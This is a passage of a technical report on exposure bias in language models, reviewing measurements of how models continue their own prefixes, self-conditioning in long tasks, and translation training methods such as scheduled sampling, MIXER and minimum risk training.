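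Whether a model learns to correct itself in words depends as much on the training signal as on the prefix. Suppose the model has written a false sum and a demonstrator supplies the next token. If the demonstrator points out the error, the model gets practice at recovery. If the demonstrator continues fluently from the wrong figure, the model learns to do the same, even though it is training on its own prefix. Developers can also write demonstrations that contain errors followed by corrections, and ordinary SFT on this stored text can teach some recovery. Training on the model's own prefixes would still add practice on the mistakes this particular model tends to make.

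## Measuring exposure bias by changing the text a model continues

In theory, a model's own prefixes could do almost no harm or a great deal, so the size of the effect has to be measured. The basic experiment is to have a model continue both text from the data and text it generated, then compare the results.

Judging the continuation is harder than swapping the prefix, because a text can usually continue in many acceptable ways. Researchers have judged continuations by human ratings, overlap with real text, and the next-token probabilities of a stronger model. Their conclusions depend partly on which measure they used.

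### Real, self-written, shuffled and random prefixes

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, ran this experiment on models they had trained on Wikipedia with the ordinary next-token loss. They first read a model's continuations of four kinds of text: 120 tokens of a real article, 20 real tokens followed by 100 of the model's own, real text with the words shuffled, and random words. They saw no noticeable difference in quality between continuations of real text and of the model's own text. After a shuffled passage about an air force officer, the model went back to fairly normal sentences about wing commanders and squadrons. Even after random words, it wrote text with basic sentence structure, though the text made little sense.

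They then defined two ratios. EB-M scores the next 20 tokens, for example by BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with real text. It divides the score after data prefixes by the score after the model's own. EB-C looks only at the next token. If $p_D$ is the true next-token distribution and $d$ a distance between distributions, then

$$\text{EB-C} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\theta}\big[d(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s),\,p_D(\cdot\mid s))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{data}}}\big[d(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s),\,p_D(\cdot\mid s))\big]}.$$

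Both ratios equal 1 if the model's own prefixes don't make its continuations worse. Nobody knows $p_D$ for real text, so for EB-C a 16-layer model served as the data distribution, and a 4-layer model was trained on text sampled from it. The table shows the range of results for prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens. The second row uses shuffled text instead of the model's own prefixes.

| Compared with data prefixes | EB-M (BLEU) | EB-C |
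|---|---|---|
| The model's own prefixes | 0.998–1.003 | 1.011–1.027 |
| Shuffled data prefixes | 1.059–1.102 | 1.869–1.886 |

Continuing from its own prefixes made the model at most about 3% worse, and the effect did not grow with length. The second row shows that the ratios can detect damage when it is present.

Human raters agreed, scoring the quality of continuations 0.02 to 0.04 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5 when the model continued its own prefixes. They scored consistency with the preceding text 0.11 to 0.13 points lower, but the model's prefixes were themselves worse, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

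In an example adapted from He and colleagues, every text has two letters, and in the data each letter is A or B with equal probability. A model starts with A 90% of the time. After A, it writes another A 90% of the time, and after B, it matches the data. Its next-letter distribution is therefore off by 0.4 after A and by 0 after B. The error averages 0.2 over the data's prefixes and 0.36 over the model's own, so EB-C, the ratio of the second to the first, is 1.8. Exposure bias is large here because the model often writes the prefix it continues worst. He and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model, since a prefix the model writes often should have been common in its training data. This argument is less convincing for long texts, where almost every prefix is new and a model can drift into a kind of text that was rare in training.

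He and colleagues also let the model write for a while after a shuffled prefix before they scored it. The longer it wrote, the smaller the penalty became, an effect they call self-recovery. This is evidence against a claim in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026), which argues from the form of the SFT loss that a model trained this way never learns to recover from failure. But they measured only whether the text returned to looking normal. Their measures would barely penalize a fluent, well-organized bill that carries a wrong sum through to the end.

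They also measured ScratchGAN, a text generator that learns by trying to fool a classifier instead of predicting the next token of real text. Most of its EB-C values were below 1, so it usually continued its own text better than real text. Its creators acknowledge that it still writes worse than models trained on next-token prediction. Low exposure bias doesn't guarantee good text, since even a model that ignored its prefix entirely would have none.

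### Accumulated error over longer texts

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite verdict with a measure taken from imitation learning. It needs an oracle, a model $o$ whose next-token probabilities serve as the standard. The error after a prefix $s$ is the KL divergence between the oracle's next-token distribution and the model's. Let $R(l)$ be the total error over $l$ tokens when the model continues its own text, and $\epsilon(l)$ the average error per token when every prefix comes from the oracle:

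$$R(l) = \sum_{t=1}^{l} \mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim d_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(o(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big], \qquad \epsilon(l) = \frac1l\sum_{t=1}^{l} \mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim d_o}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(o(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Without exposure bias, the total would be $l\,\epsilon(l)$. The excess accumulated error is the percentage by which the actual total exceeds this:

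$$\text{ExAccErr}(l) = \frac{R(l) - l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)} \times 100\%.$$

A model with an average error of 0.5 after the oracle's text and 0.7 after its own has an excess of 40%.

Arora and colleagues tested the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, and used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia as the oracle. The small model continued 20,000 Wikipedia openings of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens. The excess grew almost linearly with length, so the total error grew faster than the text. The excess also depended on the decoding method, the rule for picking tokens from the model's probabilities.

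| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (keeps the five best partial texts) | 70% | 0.81 |
| Greedy (always the most probable token) | 61% | 0.90 |
| Sampling from the top 94% of probability | 49% | 0.22 |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2, which favors unlikely tokens more | 25% | 0.16 |

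Human text scored 0.03 for repetition. (A figure caption in the same paper puts the excess for greedy decoding above 70%.)

Arora and colleagues describe total error as growing near-quadratically, as the worst-case bound predicts, but the error is far smaller than the bound. Even with an excess of 70%, the total error at 512 tokens is 1.7 times what it would be with no accumulation, while the bound would allow 512 times.

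They also argue that accumulated error causes the repetition. Changing the decoding method doesn't change the error after oracle prefixes, so they attribute the better text from sampling to less accumulation. But decoding also changes which token the model picks after a good prefix. Always taking the most probable token could make text repetitive even if the model's probabilities matched the oracle's. Excess error and repetition don't always rise together either, since beam search has more excess error than greedy decoding but less repetition.

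### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from different decoding methods. He and colleagues mainly sampled from the full distribution, whereas Arora and colleagues' most striking numbers are for greedy decoding and beam search. But even with full sampling, Arora and colleagues found an excess of 39%, compared with He and colleagues' 1–3%.

Length explains much of the rest. If the excess rises linearly to 39% at 512 tokens, the error accumulated over the first 60 tokens is only about 5% too high, and the error on the 60th token is about 9% too high. He et al. put the figure for that length at about 1%, plus or minus one percentage point. They also found similar results with prefixes of up to 100 tokens, so length probably isn't the whole explanation.

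The choice of oracle may explain the rest. Arora and colleagues seem to have tested GPT-2 as released, because they quote its performance on the Wikipedia dataset without any training on it. If so, the oracle's prefixes differ from the text the model learned from. As the model writes, it may drift from encyclopedia prose toward ordinary web text, where the predictions of an oracle specialized in Wikipedia would differ more from its own. The measure would count this as accumulated error even though the text had become more like the model's training data. He and colleagues' test of next-token distributions is closer to what exposure bias means, because the small model had learned from samples of the model used as the standard.

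For short texts sampled from the full distribution, the small figure from He and colleagues is the better estimate. Arora and colleagues give some reason to expect more harm in longer texts and with greedy decoding, though their percentages may be too high. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because their models were tiny by today's standards and wrote free-form text, where few apparent errors can be definitely called wrong.

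### Current models and their own earlier mistakes

The best evidence for recent models comes from a task with right answers. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that maps common words to numbers. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best of the models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

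This alone doesn't show exposure bias. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability $p$, it completes $t$ steps without an error with probability $p^t$, so its chance of a perfect run falls below one half after about

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps. That is 69 steps for an accuracy of 99%, and 15 steps for about 95.5%. Long tasks fail more often than short ones even when earlier mistakes have no effect on later ones.

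Sinha and colleagues therefore scored each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the task went on. One possible reason is that the context was getting longer. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work in which length alone hurts performance, even when the added text is only whitespace. The other possible reason is that the model's own mistakes led it to make more.

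To separate the effect of context length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect, so length alone was no longer a problem for them. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with long contexts but were no less prone to self-conditioning.

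These results fit the definition of exposure bias, since the errors become rarer when a correct prefix replaces a faulty one. The model may make these errors because it is continuing a pattern, though researchers usually attribute exposure bias to unfamiliar prefixes. In ordinary text, a page with many wrong sums is likely to have another wrong sum next, so a good next-token predictor should predict one. Sinha and colleagues suggest much the same explanation and compare the effect to how models pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt. If they are right, better imitation of text won't fix the problem, and the model needs a training signal that favors the right answer after a run of wrong ones.

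It also explains how He and colleagues could find recovery when Sinha and colleagues found none. A language model can write a normal sentence after a shuffled passage because little in that sentence depends on the passage. But in the running-sum task, the model has to keep using its earlier answers.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models used thinking mode, writing out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the pattern. Another explanation they offer is that the reasoning from earlier turns is deleted from the context, so the model reasons afresh at each turn.

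The first explanation can't be enough by itself, because these Qwen3 models use the same weights with thinking on or off, and they show self-conditioning when it is off. At most, reinforcement learning taught the models a way of reasoning that protects them while they use it. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When Sinha and colleagues cut the older turns from the context, accuracy improved in Gemma3 12B, a model without thinking. Asking models to check their earlier totals worked less well. It helped Gemma3 models in early turns, but the extra text then filled their context window.

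Most of the models that showed self-conditioning were released chat models, which developers normally train with human preferences or other rewards after SFT. If these models were trained this way, the training did not remove self-conditioning, though it may have reduced it. Finding out would require comparing the same models before and after that training.

Thinking models can also stay accurate over long stretches of their own text. GPT-5 could correctly add more than 2,100 numbers in a single turn at least 80% of the time. If it could never correct a mistake, this would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so output length alone is probably even less of a problem now.

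The evidence is weaker for more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues searched other researchers' notes on failed runs of AI agents, which are models that act in several steps using tools, for cases where the agent kept repeating a mistake or building on it. They estimate that this happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, an online shopping task, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores. They warn that deciding which steps count as wrong is a matter of judgment. Nobody reran these tasks with the mistakes removed from the history, so some of the agents might have failed anyway.

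### Using the measure to compare training methods

Researchers who train small student models to imitate larger teachers have adopted Arora and colleagues' measure, using the teacher as the oracle. The measure suits this setting well because the oracle is the model the student is trained to match.

*MiniLLM* (2023) compared a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 student trained on its own text with students trained only on fixed text. The excess error of the fixed-text students kept growing as their outputs got longer. The student trained on its own text had much lower excess error, which stopped accumulating after about 150 tokens. One would expect this result if training on a model's own prefixes corrects exposure bias.

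Two newer methods reduce the excess error without having the student write whole responses during training. *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) trained students only on fixed text, matching the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its output, and got a clearly lower excess than standard distillation. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. At each position in a stored response, the student proposes four next tokens, and training matches its predictions after each one to the teacher's. The student therefore trains on prefixes that are one token away from the data. Its excess error stayed between -10% and 10%, compared with about 30% for students trained with SFT or standard distillation.

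In that comparison, the SFT student's excess rose quickly and then leveled off at 30%. A constant percentage means total error grows in proportion to length, so the student was worse on its own text but its errors did not compound. The excess kept growing for MiniLLM's baselines, but the two kinds of student differ in too many ways to say why the results differ.

Excess error is also a ratio, so a method can lower it by raising the denominator, the error after the teacher's text. Suppose a student's average error is 1.0 after the teacher's text and 1.3 after its own, an excess of 30%. If new training raises the first figure to 1.2 and leaves the second unchanged, the excess falls to 8%, although the student has not improved on either kind of text. MiniLLM may show some of this effect. On human-written responses, a larger student trained on its own text had a loss of 3.95, compared with 3.89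 after SFT and 3.55 for the teacher. Its loss was therefore about 18% further from the teacher's than the SFT student's was. MiniLLM's student did write better responses by other measures, so its gains aren't an artifact of the ratio. But a low excess error is good evidence only if the error on the model's own text has also fallen.

### The missing before-and-after measurement

None of these comparisons involves human preferences. A limited search found no study that measures exposure bias in the same model before and after preference fine-tuning, though one may exist. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that exposure bias may matter less than people think, but its experiment varies how much of the training data comes from the model itself. It doesn't measure how well the trained model continues its own text.

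In the closest study, *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined agents that work in a computer's command line. They found that eight kinds of misstep made up 52.1% of a 4-billion-parameter model's wrong steps, then trained the model with reinforcement learning that started from the points where these missteps occur. Afterwards, the model repeated the measured missteps 43% to 57% less often on prefixes not used in training. This shows that training at the points where a model goes wrong can improve its behavior there. But the reward came from passing tests and avoiding the misstep, not from human preferences, and the figures don't compare the model's own prefixes with correct ones.

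A direct test could build on He and colleagues' design. Let $Q_M(\text{data})$ be the average rating of model $M$'s continuations after correct prefixes from the data, and $Q_M(\text{own})$ the average after its own. The exposure gap is $G_M = Q_M(\text{data}) - Q_M(\text{own})$. The gain that users see from preference fine-tuning (PFT) then splits exactly into two parts:

$$Q_{\text{PFT}}(\text{own}) - Q_{\text{SFT}}(\text{own}) = \big[Q_{\text{PFT}}(\text{data}) - Q_{\text{SFT}}(\text{data})\big] + \big[G_{\text{SFT}} - G_{\text{PFT}}\big].$$

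The first part is improvement that shows up even after a correct prefix, so it can't come from correcting exposure bias. The second is the reduction in the exposure gap. With invented ratings out of ten, the results might look like this:

| Model | After data prefixes | After its own prefixes | Exposure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Preference fine-tuned | 6.8 | 6.7 | 0.1 |

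Users would see a gain of 1.2 points. Better continuations of correct text would account for 0.8 points, and a smaller exposure gap would account for the other 0.4, or one third of the gain.

Even a clear result of this kind would not show that training on the model's own text had closed the gap, because offline preference fine-tuning might also close it by teaching the model not to write bad openings. The experiment would therefore have to train separate copies of one SFT model with offline preferences, online preferences, and on-policy imitation. Giving each copy the same faulty prefixes, written by the original SFT model, would show whether it had learned to recover from mistakes or only to avoid them.

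Preference fine-tuning often changes a model's style, which may make a human-written opening less familiar to the model than its own. The exposure gap would then look smaller than it is, or even negative, so the correct prefixes should come from several sources. Continuations should be short, because after a few sentences the model is continuing its own text in both conditions. Raters should judge each continuation before they see the prefix, as in He and colleagues' quality ratings. A task like the running sum would need no raters, and testing one model on it before and after preference fine-tuning would show whether the training weakens self-conditioning.

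## Machine translation: training against exposure bias before human preferences

Researchers were trying to correct exposure bias years before preference fine-tuning became common. Much of this work was on machine translation, where a model reads a sentence in one language (the source) and writes it in another. Each training example pairs a source with a human translation, the reference. Translation researchers use the term "likelihood training" for ordinary training with the SFT loss. The work on exposure bias used no human comparisons of outputs, so any gain over likelihood training gives some idea of what the correction can achieve without human preference information.

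Most results are in BLEU points, on a scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, report that beam search usually adds one or two points. They also named exposure bias and described it alongside a second defect of likelihood training, which is that the loss scores one word at a time even though the quality of the whole output is what matters. Several of the best-known methods fix both defects at once, so it is hard to tell how much of their gains comes from correcting exposure bias.

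### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, changed only the prefix. Their algorithm goes through a training example from left to right and computes the loss on each correct token as usual. It then flips a weighted coin to decide which token to add to the prefix. With probability $\epsilon$ it adds the correct token, and otherwise it adds one that the model predicts at that point. Training starts with $\epsilon = 1$, which is ordinary likelihood training, and lowers it gradually, because an untrained model would fill the prefix with nonsense. As *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out, the loss differs from the ordinary one only in the prefix:

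$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, \tilde y_{<t}),$$

where $\tilde y_{<t}$ is the mixture of correct and predicted tokens.

On image captioning, scheduled sampling raised BLEU from 28.8 to 30.6. Some of this gain may come from noise in the prefix, since inserting random words instead of the model's predictions raised the score to 29.2. A model that trained on its own predictions from the start scored only 11.2.

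The target $y_t$ is still the reference's token for that position, whatever the model has written. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the prefix is "I took a walk", so the loss trains the model to write "walk" again. DAgger's expert would supply a suitable target, but such targets are hard to find for every partial translation. Scheduled sampling therefore only roughly approximates on-policy imitation.

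Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that the objective is inconsistent: even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, minimizing it does not recover the true distribution. Take texts of two tokens. When the model's own token replaces the first one, the second token's target comes from a text whose real first token the model never sees. The best it can do is predict how common each second token is overall. If the model has learned the right frequencies for the first token, its best prediction for the second is

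$$\pi(y_2 \mid y_1) = \epsilon\, P(y_2 \mid y_1) + (1-\epsilon)\, P(y_2),$$

where $P$ is the true distribution. Suppose half the texts are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles". At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the model learns to follow "New" with "York" only 75% of the time, and at $\epsilon = 0$ only 50%. Likelihood training would get it right every time. Huszár concludes that scheduled sampling pushes a model toward memorizing which tokens are common at each position and ignoring the prefix.

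Something like this seems to have happened in Bengio and colleagues' speech recognition experiment, where the model labeled each short slice of audio. With scheduled sampling, the error rate rose from 15.0% to 34.3% when the model was given correct previous labels, and fell from 46.0% to 34.5% when it relied on its own. The nearly equal rates suggest that the model had largely stopped using previous labels and was relying on the audio. This works well when the input nearly determines the output, but it would work badly for open-ended text, which depends much more on what the model has already written.

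Results in translation were mixed. *Dynamic Oracle for Neural Machine Translation in Decoding Phase* (2017) reports that scheduled sampling did not look promising. *Bridging the Gap between Training and Inference for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2019) reports gains of 0.7 to 1.2 BLEU points.

### Adding the evaluation metric

Ranzato and colleagues' method, MIXER, uses reinforcement learning with a translation's BLEU score against the reference as the reward. Reinforcement learning fails from a random start because a model choosing among thousands of words almost never produces a good translation. MIXER therefore starts with a likelihood-trained model. It first applies reinforcement learning only to the last two or three tokens of each output and keeps the likelihood loss for the rest. It then moves the boundary back a few tokens at a time until reinforcement learning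 covers the whole output.

Ranzato and colleagues also tested scheduled sampling, which they called Data as Demonstrator. The table gives scores for greedy decoding. ROUGE-2 measures how many of the reference's word pairs appear in the output.

| Task | Likelihood | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Image captioning (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |
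| Headline writing (ROUGE-2) | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |

Scheduled sampling changes only the prefixes, while MIXER also adds a reward. Scheduled sampling achieved about 80% of MIXER's gain in translation and 26% in captioning, but it made results worse in headline writing. Headlines average about ten words, so errors have little room to accumulate.

Zhang and colleagues later compared the two methods on stronger translation systems and found them about equal. On Chinese–English, scheduled sampling gained 1.2 points and MIXER 1.1. On English–German, the gains were 0.7 and 0.9 with an older architecture, and 0.7 and 0.6 with a Transformer, the architecture language models use today. In translation, changing the prefixes may be enough to get most of MIXER's benefit. But scheduled sampling might also help by preventing overfitting, as random noise does.

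Zhang and colleagues' own method inserts words from whichever of the model's translations best matches the reference. It gained 2.4 points on Chinese–English. They attribute this mainly to correcting exposure bias, because their model gave 65% of the reference words a higher probability than the baseline did. This is weak evidence because almost any improvement to the model could have the same effect.

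Minimum risk training (MRT) is a simpler way to train on whole outputs. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, sampled up to 100 translations of each source, $S(x)$, and minimized their expected loss:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{\tilde y\in S(x)} Q_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde y,y), \qquad Q_\theta(\tilde y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S(x)}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}.$$

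The loss $\Delta$ is usually the negative sentence-level BLEU score. $Q_\theta$ rescales the model's probabilities to sum to one over the sample, and a small $\alpha$ makes them more even. In Shen and colleagues' example, three candidates score 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the expected score is 0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 raises it to 0.83. The objective resembles the one for preference fine-tuning, with BLEU in place of a reward model and no KL penalty.

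MRT raised BLEU by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five Chinese–English test sets, by 1.4 on English–French and by 1.6 on English–German. Two evaluators compared 100 pairs of Chinese–English translations without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred MRT's version about 54% of the time and the likelihood-trained model's about 23%, and rated the rest equal.

MRT, like MIXER, trains the model on its own outputs and optimizes the evaluation metric. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) says MRT produces more natural translations because it reduces the gap between training and evaluation, but that gap includes differences in both the prefixes and the loss.

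The change in BLEU depends on the metric used in training. Shen and colleagues ran MRT with three different metrics on the same Chinese–English data. Training on BLEU raised the BLEU score from 30.5 to 36.7, and training on NIST, another overlap metric, raised it to 32.3. Training on the number of edits needed to match the reference lowered it slightly, to 30.1. All three models trained on their own outputs, so the difference between a gain of 6.2 points and a small loss comes from the metric. Ranzato and colleagues found a similar effect in headline writing, where training on ROUGE lowered BLEU from 8.2 to 5.8, while training on BLEU raised it to 9.3.

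### Smaller gains on better systems

Several groups trained on the same German–English collection of talk subtitles, so we can see how the gain changed as systems improved. *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) reports two of the results below, one for a small older model and one for a much better model. The last result is from *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020).

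| System | Likelihood | With whole-output training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranzato and colleagues (MIXER) | 17.7 | 20.7 | 3.0 |
| Edunov and colleagues, small model (MRT) | 23.9 | 26.7 | 2.8 |
| Edunov and colleagues, better model (MRT) | 32.2 | 32.8 | 0.6 |
| Wang and Sennrich (MRT) | 34.7 | 35.2 | 0.5 |

The setups differ in decoding and other details, but the trend is clear. On a much larger English–French dataset with 35.5 million sentence pairs, Edunov and colleagues gained only 0.4 BLEU points, and 0.2 after they improved the baseline. The trend fits what imitation theory predicts for models that match their demonstrations closely. It also suggests that correcting exposure bias can add little to the BLEU score of a strong translation system, since even these small gains include the benefit of optimizing the metric.

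Edunov and colleagues also compared training on fresh samples with training on samples generated once, before MRT began. The fixed samples raised the score by 0.2 points and the fresh ones by 0.6. The starting model had generated the fixed samples, so their prefixes were also the model's own. Edunov and colleagues suggest another explanation for the difference, which is that the model may quickly learn to tell a fixed set of candidates apart and then gain little from further training on them.

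### Hallucination on unfamiliar text

Wang and Sennrich suspected that the main benefit didn't show up in average scores on familiar text. Translation models often hallucinate when a source sentence is unlike their training data, writing a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. To test whether exposure bias contributes to this, they trained a German–English model on medical text and tested it on medical text, IT manuals, laws, the Koran and film subtitles. They also trained a German–Romansh model on 100,000 sentence pairs of legal text and tested it on legal text and blogs. They trained each model with likelihood training first and then with MRT on the same kind of text, sampling four translations per source. The table shows average BLEU over three runs.

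| Training text and test text | Likelihood | MRT |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, tested on medical | 58.9 | 58.8 |
| Medical, tested on the four other kinds | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| Legal, tested on legal | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Legal, tested on blogs | 18.0 | 18.7 |

MRT helped only on unfamiliar text, where the gains were small and the translations were still poor, with scores of 12 and 19. These models used label smoothing, which discourages a model from putting all its probability on one token. Without label smoothing, MRT raised scores by 0.5 points on the four unfamiliar kinds of text and 0.1 on blogs, well within the variation between runs.

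The effect on hallucination was larger. Two native German speakers rated the German–English translations. On unfamiliar text, MRT reduced the share of translations that were hallucinations from 33% to 26% with label smoothing, and from 35% to 29% without it. On medical text, the likelihood-trained models hallucinated only 1–2% of the time, so there was little to correct. Label smoothing by itself raised BLEU on unfamiliar text by 1.5 points but cut hallucinations only from 35% to 33%, so better translation in general doesn't fully explain MRT's effect.

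In one example, the source means "We found him", but the likelihood-trained model wrote "Do not pass it", which sounds like a medicine leaflet. To see why this happens, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct translation and to an unrelated medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar sources, the correct translation had a clearly higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that, the next word of either sentence was about equally likely. Once the model has begun a wrong sentence, its probabilities therefore do little to bring it back to the source's meaning. MRT widened the gap between the two sentences at later tokens. On medical sources, the model had a similar weakness later in the sentence, but it gave the correct opening such a high relative probability that it seldom started a wrong sentence.

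Exposure bias can therefore explain why a hallucination continues but not why it starts. When the model writes the first wrong word of a translation, it has made no earlier mistakes, so the unfamiliar source must have caused the error.

This account also helps explain the beam search problem, in which translations tend to get worse when the search considers more candidates. Beam search looks for the output with the highest probability under the model, unlike best-of-n, which ranks outputs with a separate scorer. Suppose the first word of a correct translation has probability 0.2 and each later word 0.4, while the first word of a hallucination has probability 0.02 and each later word 0.5. After 11 more words, the hallucination is more probable overall. A narrow beam would have dropped it at the first word, but a wide beam may keep it long enough for it to overtake the correct translation.

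On unfamiliar text, the models with label smoothing gave these results (hallucination rates in brackets):

| Candidates kept | Likelihood | MRT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 (27%) | 11.3 (24%) |
| 4 | 11.2 (33%) | 12.0 (26%) |
| 50 | 9.4 (39%) | 10.9 (32%) |

With label smoothing, MRT's lead grew from 0.7 to 1.5 points as the beam widened. Without label smoothing, the lead at 50 candidates was only 0.6 points, and going from 1 to 50 candidates raised the hallucination rate by nine percentage points with or without MRT. The evidence that MRT eases the beam search problem therefore comes mostly from the comparison with label smoothing.

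### Whether the prefixes or the metric reduced hallucination

Wang and Sennrich conclude that the importance of exposure bias varies with the dataset and that methods like MRT are most useful when test text differs from training text. Their evidence supports the claim about MRT better than the claim about exposure bias, because MRT also optimizes BLEU and its gains may come partly from that. MRT heavily penalizes any hallucination in its sample, since hallucinations share almost no phrases with the reference. The next section covers experiments that use a constant reward, which carries no information about similarity to the reference.

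Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, provide some evidence that the prefixes matter. They estimated how much the source and the words already written each contributed to a prediction. Even one random word at the start sharply reduced the source's influence. MRT increased that influence, and so did replacing 10% of the words in the training prefixes with random ones, which involves no metric. But they did not measure hallucinations or translation quality in this experiment, and random words are not the model's own mistakes.

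*Addressing Exposure Bias With Document Minimum Risk Training* (Saunders and Byrne, 2020) studied something closer to SFT. Saunders and Byrne fine-tuned existing medical translation models on a small set of article abstracts. In many training pairs, only the English side had a title, which was in square brackets. Given one such title, a model fine-tuned with likelihood training on English–German pairs output only "Zusammenfassung" ("summary"), but it translated the title when fine-tuned with a variant of MRT instead. Across four translation directions, the variant gained between 0 and 0.9 BLEU points on the test data.

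Saunders and Byrne call this exposure bias, but they use the term for harm from flawed training pairs. Under this report's definition, the problem is imperfect demonstrations, because the first word was already wrong. Training on whole outputs can therefore repair faults unrelated to the model's own prefixes.

### What this suggests for instruction-following models

Users ask for things that no set of demonstrations covers. If Wang and Sennrich's result carries over, training on the model's own outputs should help little on prompts like those in the SFT data and more on prompts unlike them. An average win rate could hide this difference, so researchers would need to score the two kinds of prompts separately.

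The analogy is weak in several places. Wang and Sennrich's models were trained on only one narrow kind of text, whereas a large language model is trained on a vast range of text before SFT, so few prompts are as unfamiliar to it as a verse of the Koran is to a model trained only on medical text. A chat model's false statement may also come from missing knowledge, which correcting exposure bias would not supply. Chat models usually sample their responses instead of using a wide beam, so they avoid the setting in which hallucinations were most common. But their responses can be far longer than a translated sentence, so an early mistake can affect more of the text that follows.

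Preference fine-tuning also often adds new prompts, whereas Wang and Sennrich used the same kind of text for MRT as for likelihood training. If a preference-tuned model does better on unusual requests, that may be only because it trained on more of them.

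## Training on a model's own outputs without new human judgments

The translation methods that trained on whole outputs combined the model's own prefixes with a reward such as BLEU. Researchers can separate the effects of the two by still sampling outputs from the model but giving every output the same reward, or a random one. If the benefit comes from training on its own prefixes, the model should still improve.

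### Why a constant reward has no average effect

Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected reward of a model's responses to prompt $x$. Its gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to raise it fastest, is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

This is the policy-gradient formula. The simplest algorithm based on it, REINFORCE, samples a response and makes it more probable in proportion to its reward. If every response earns the same reward $c$, the gradient becomes

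$$c\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = c\sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = c\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so the pushes toward different responses cancel on average.

The same cancellation happens at every prefix. Suppose a model has just written that 17 times 6 is 112, and it corrects itself 20% of the time. Let a parameter $s$ set the probability of a correction, $\sigma(s) = 0.2$. Training on a sampled correction raises $s$ by 0.8 units, and training on any other sample lowers it by 0.2. The average change is $0.2 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0$. If only corrections earn a reward, the average change is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, and the model learns to correct itself more often. Training a model on its own prefixes therefore corrects nothing unless some signal distinguishes good continuations from bad ones.

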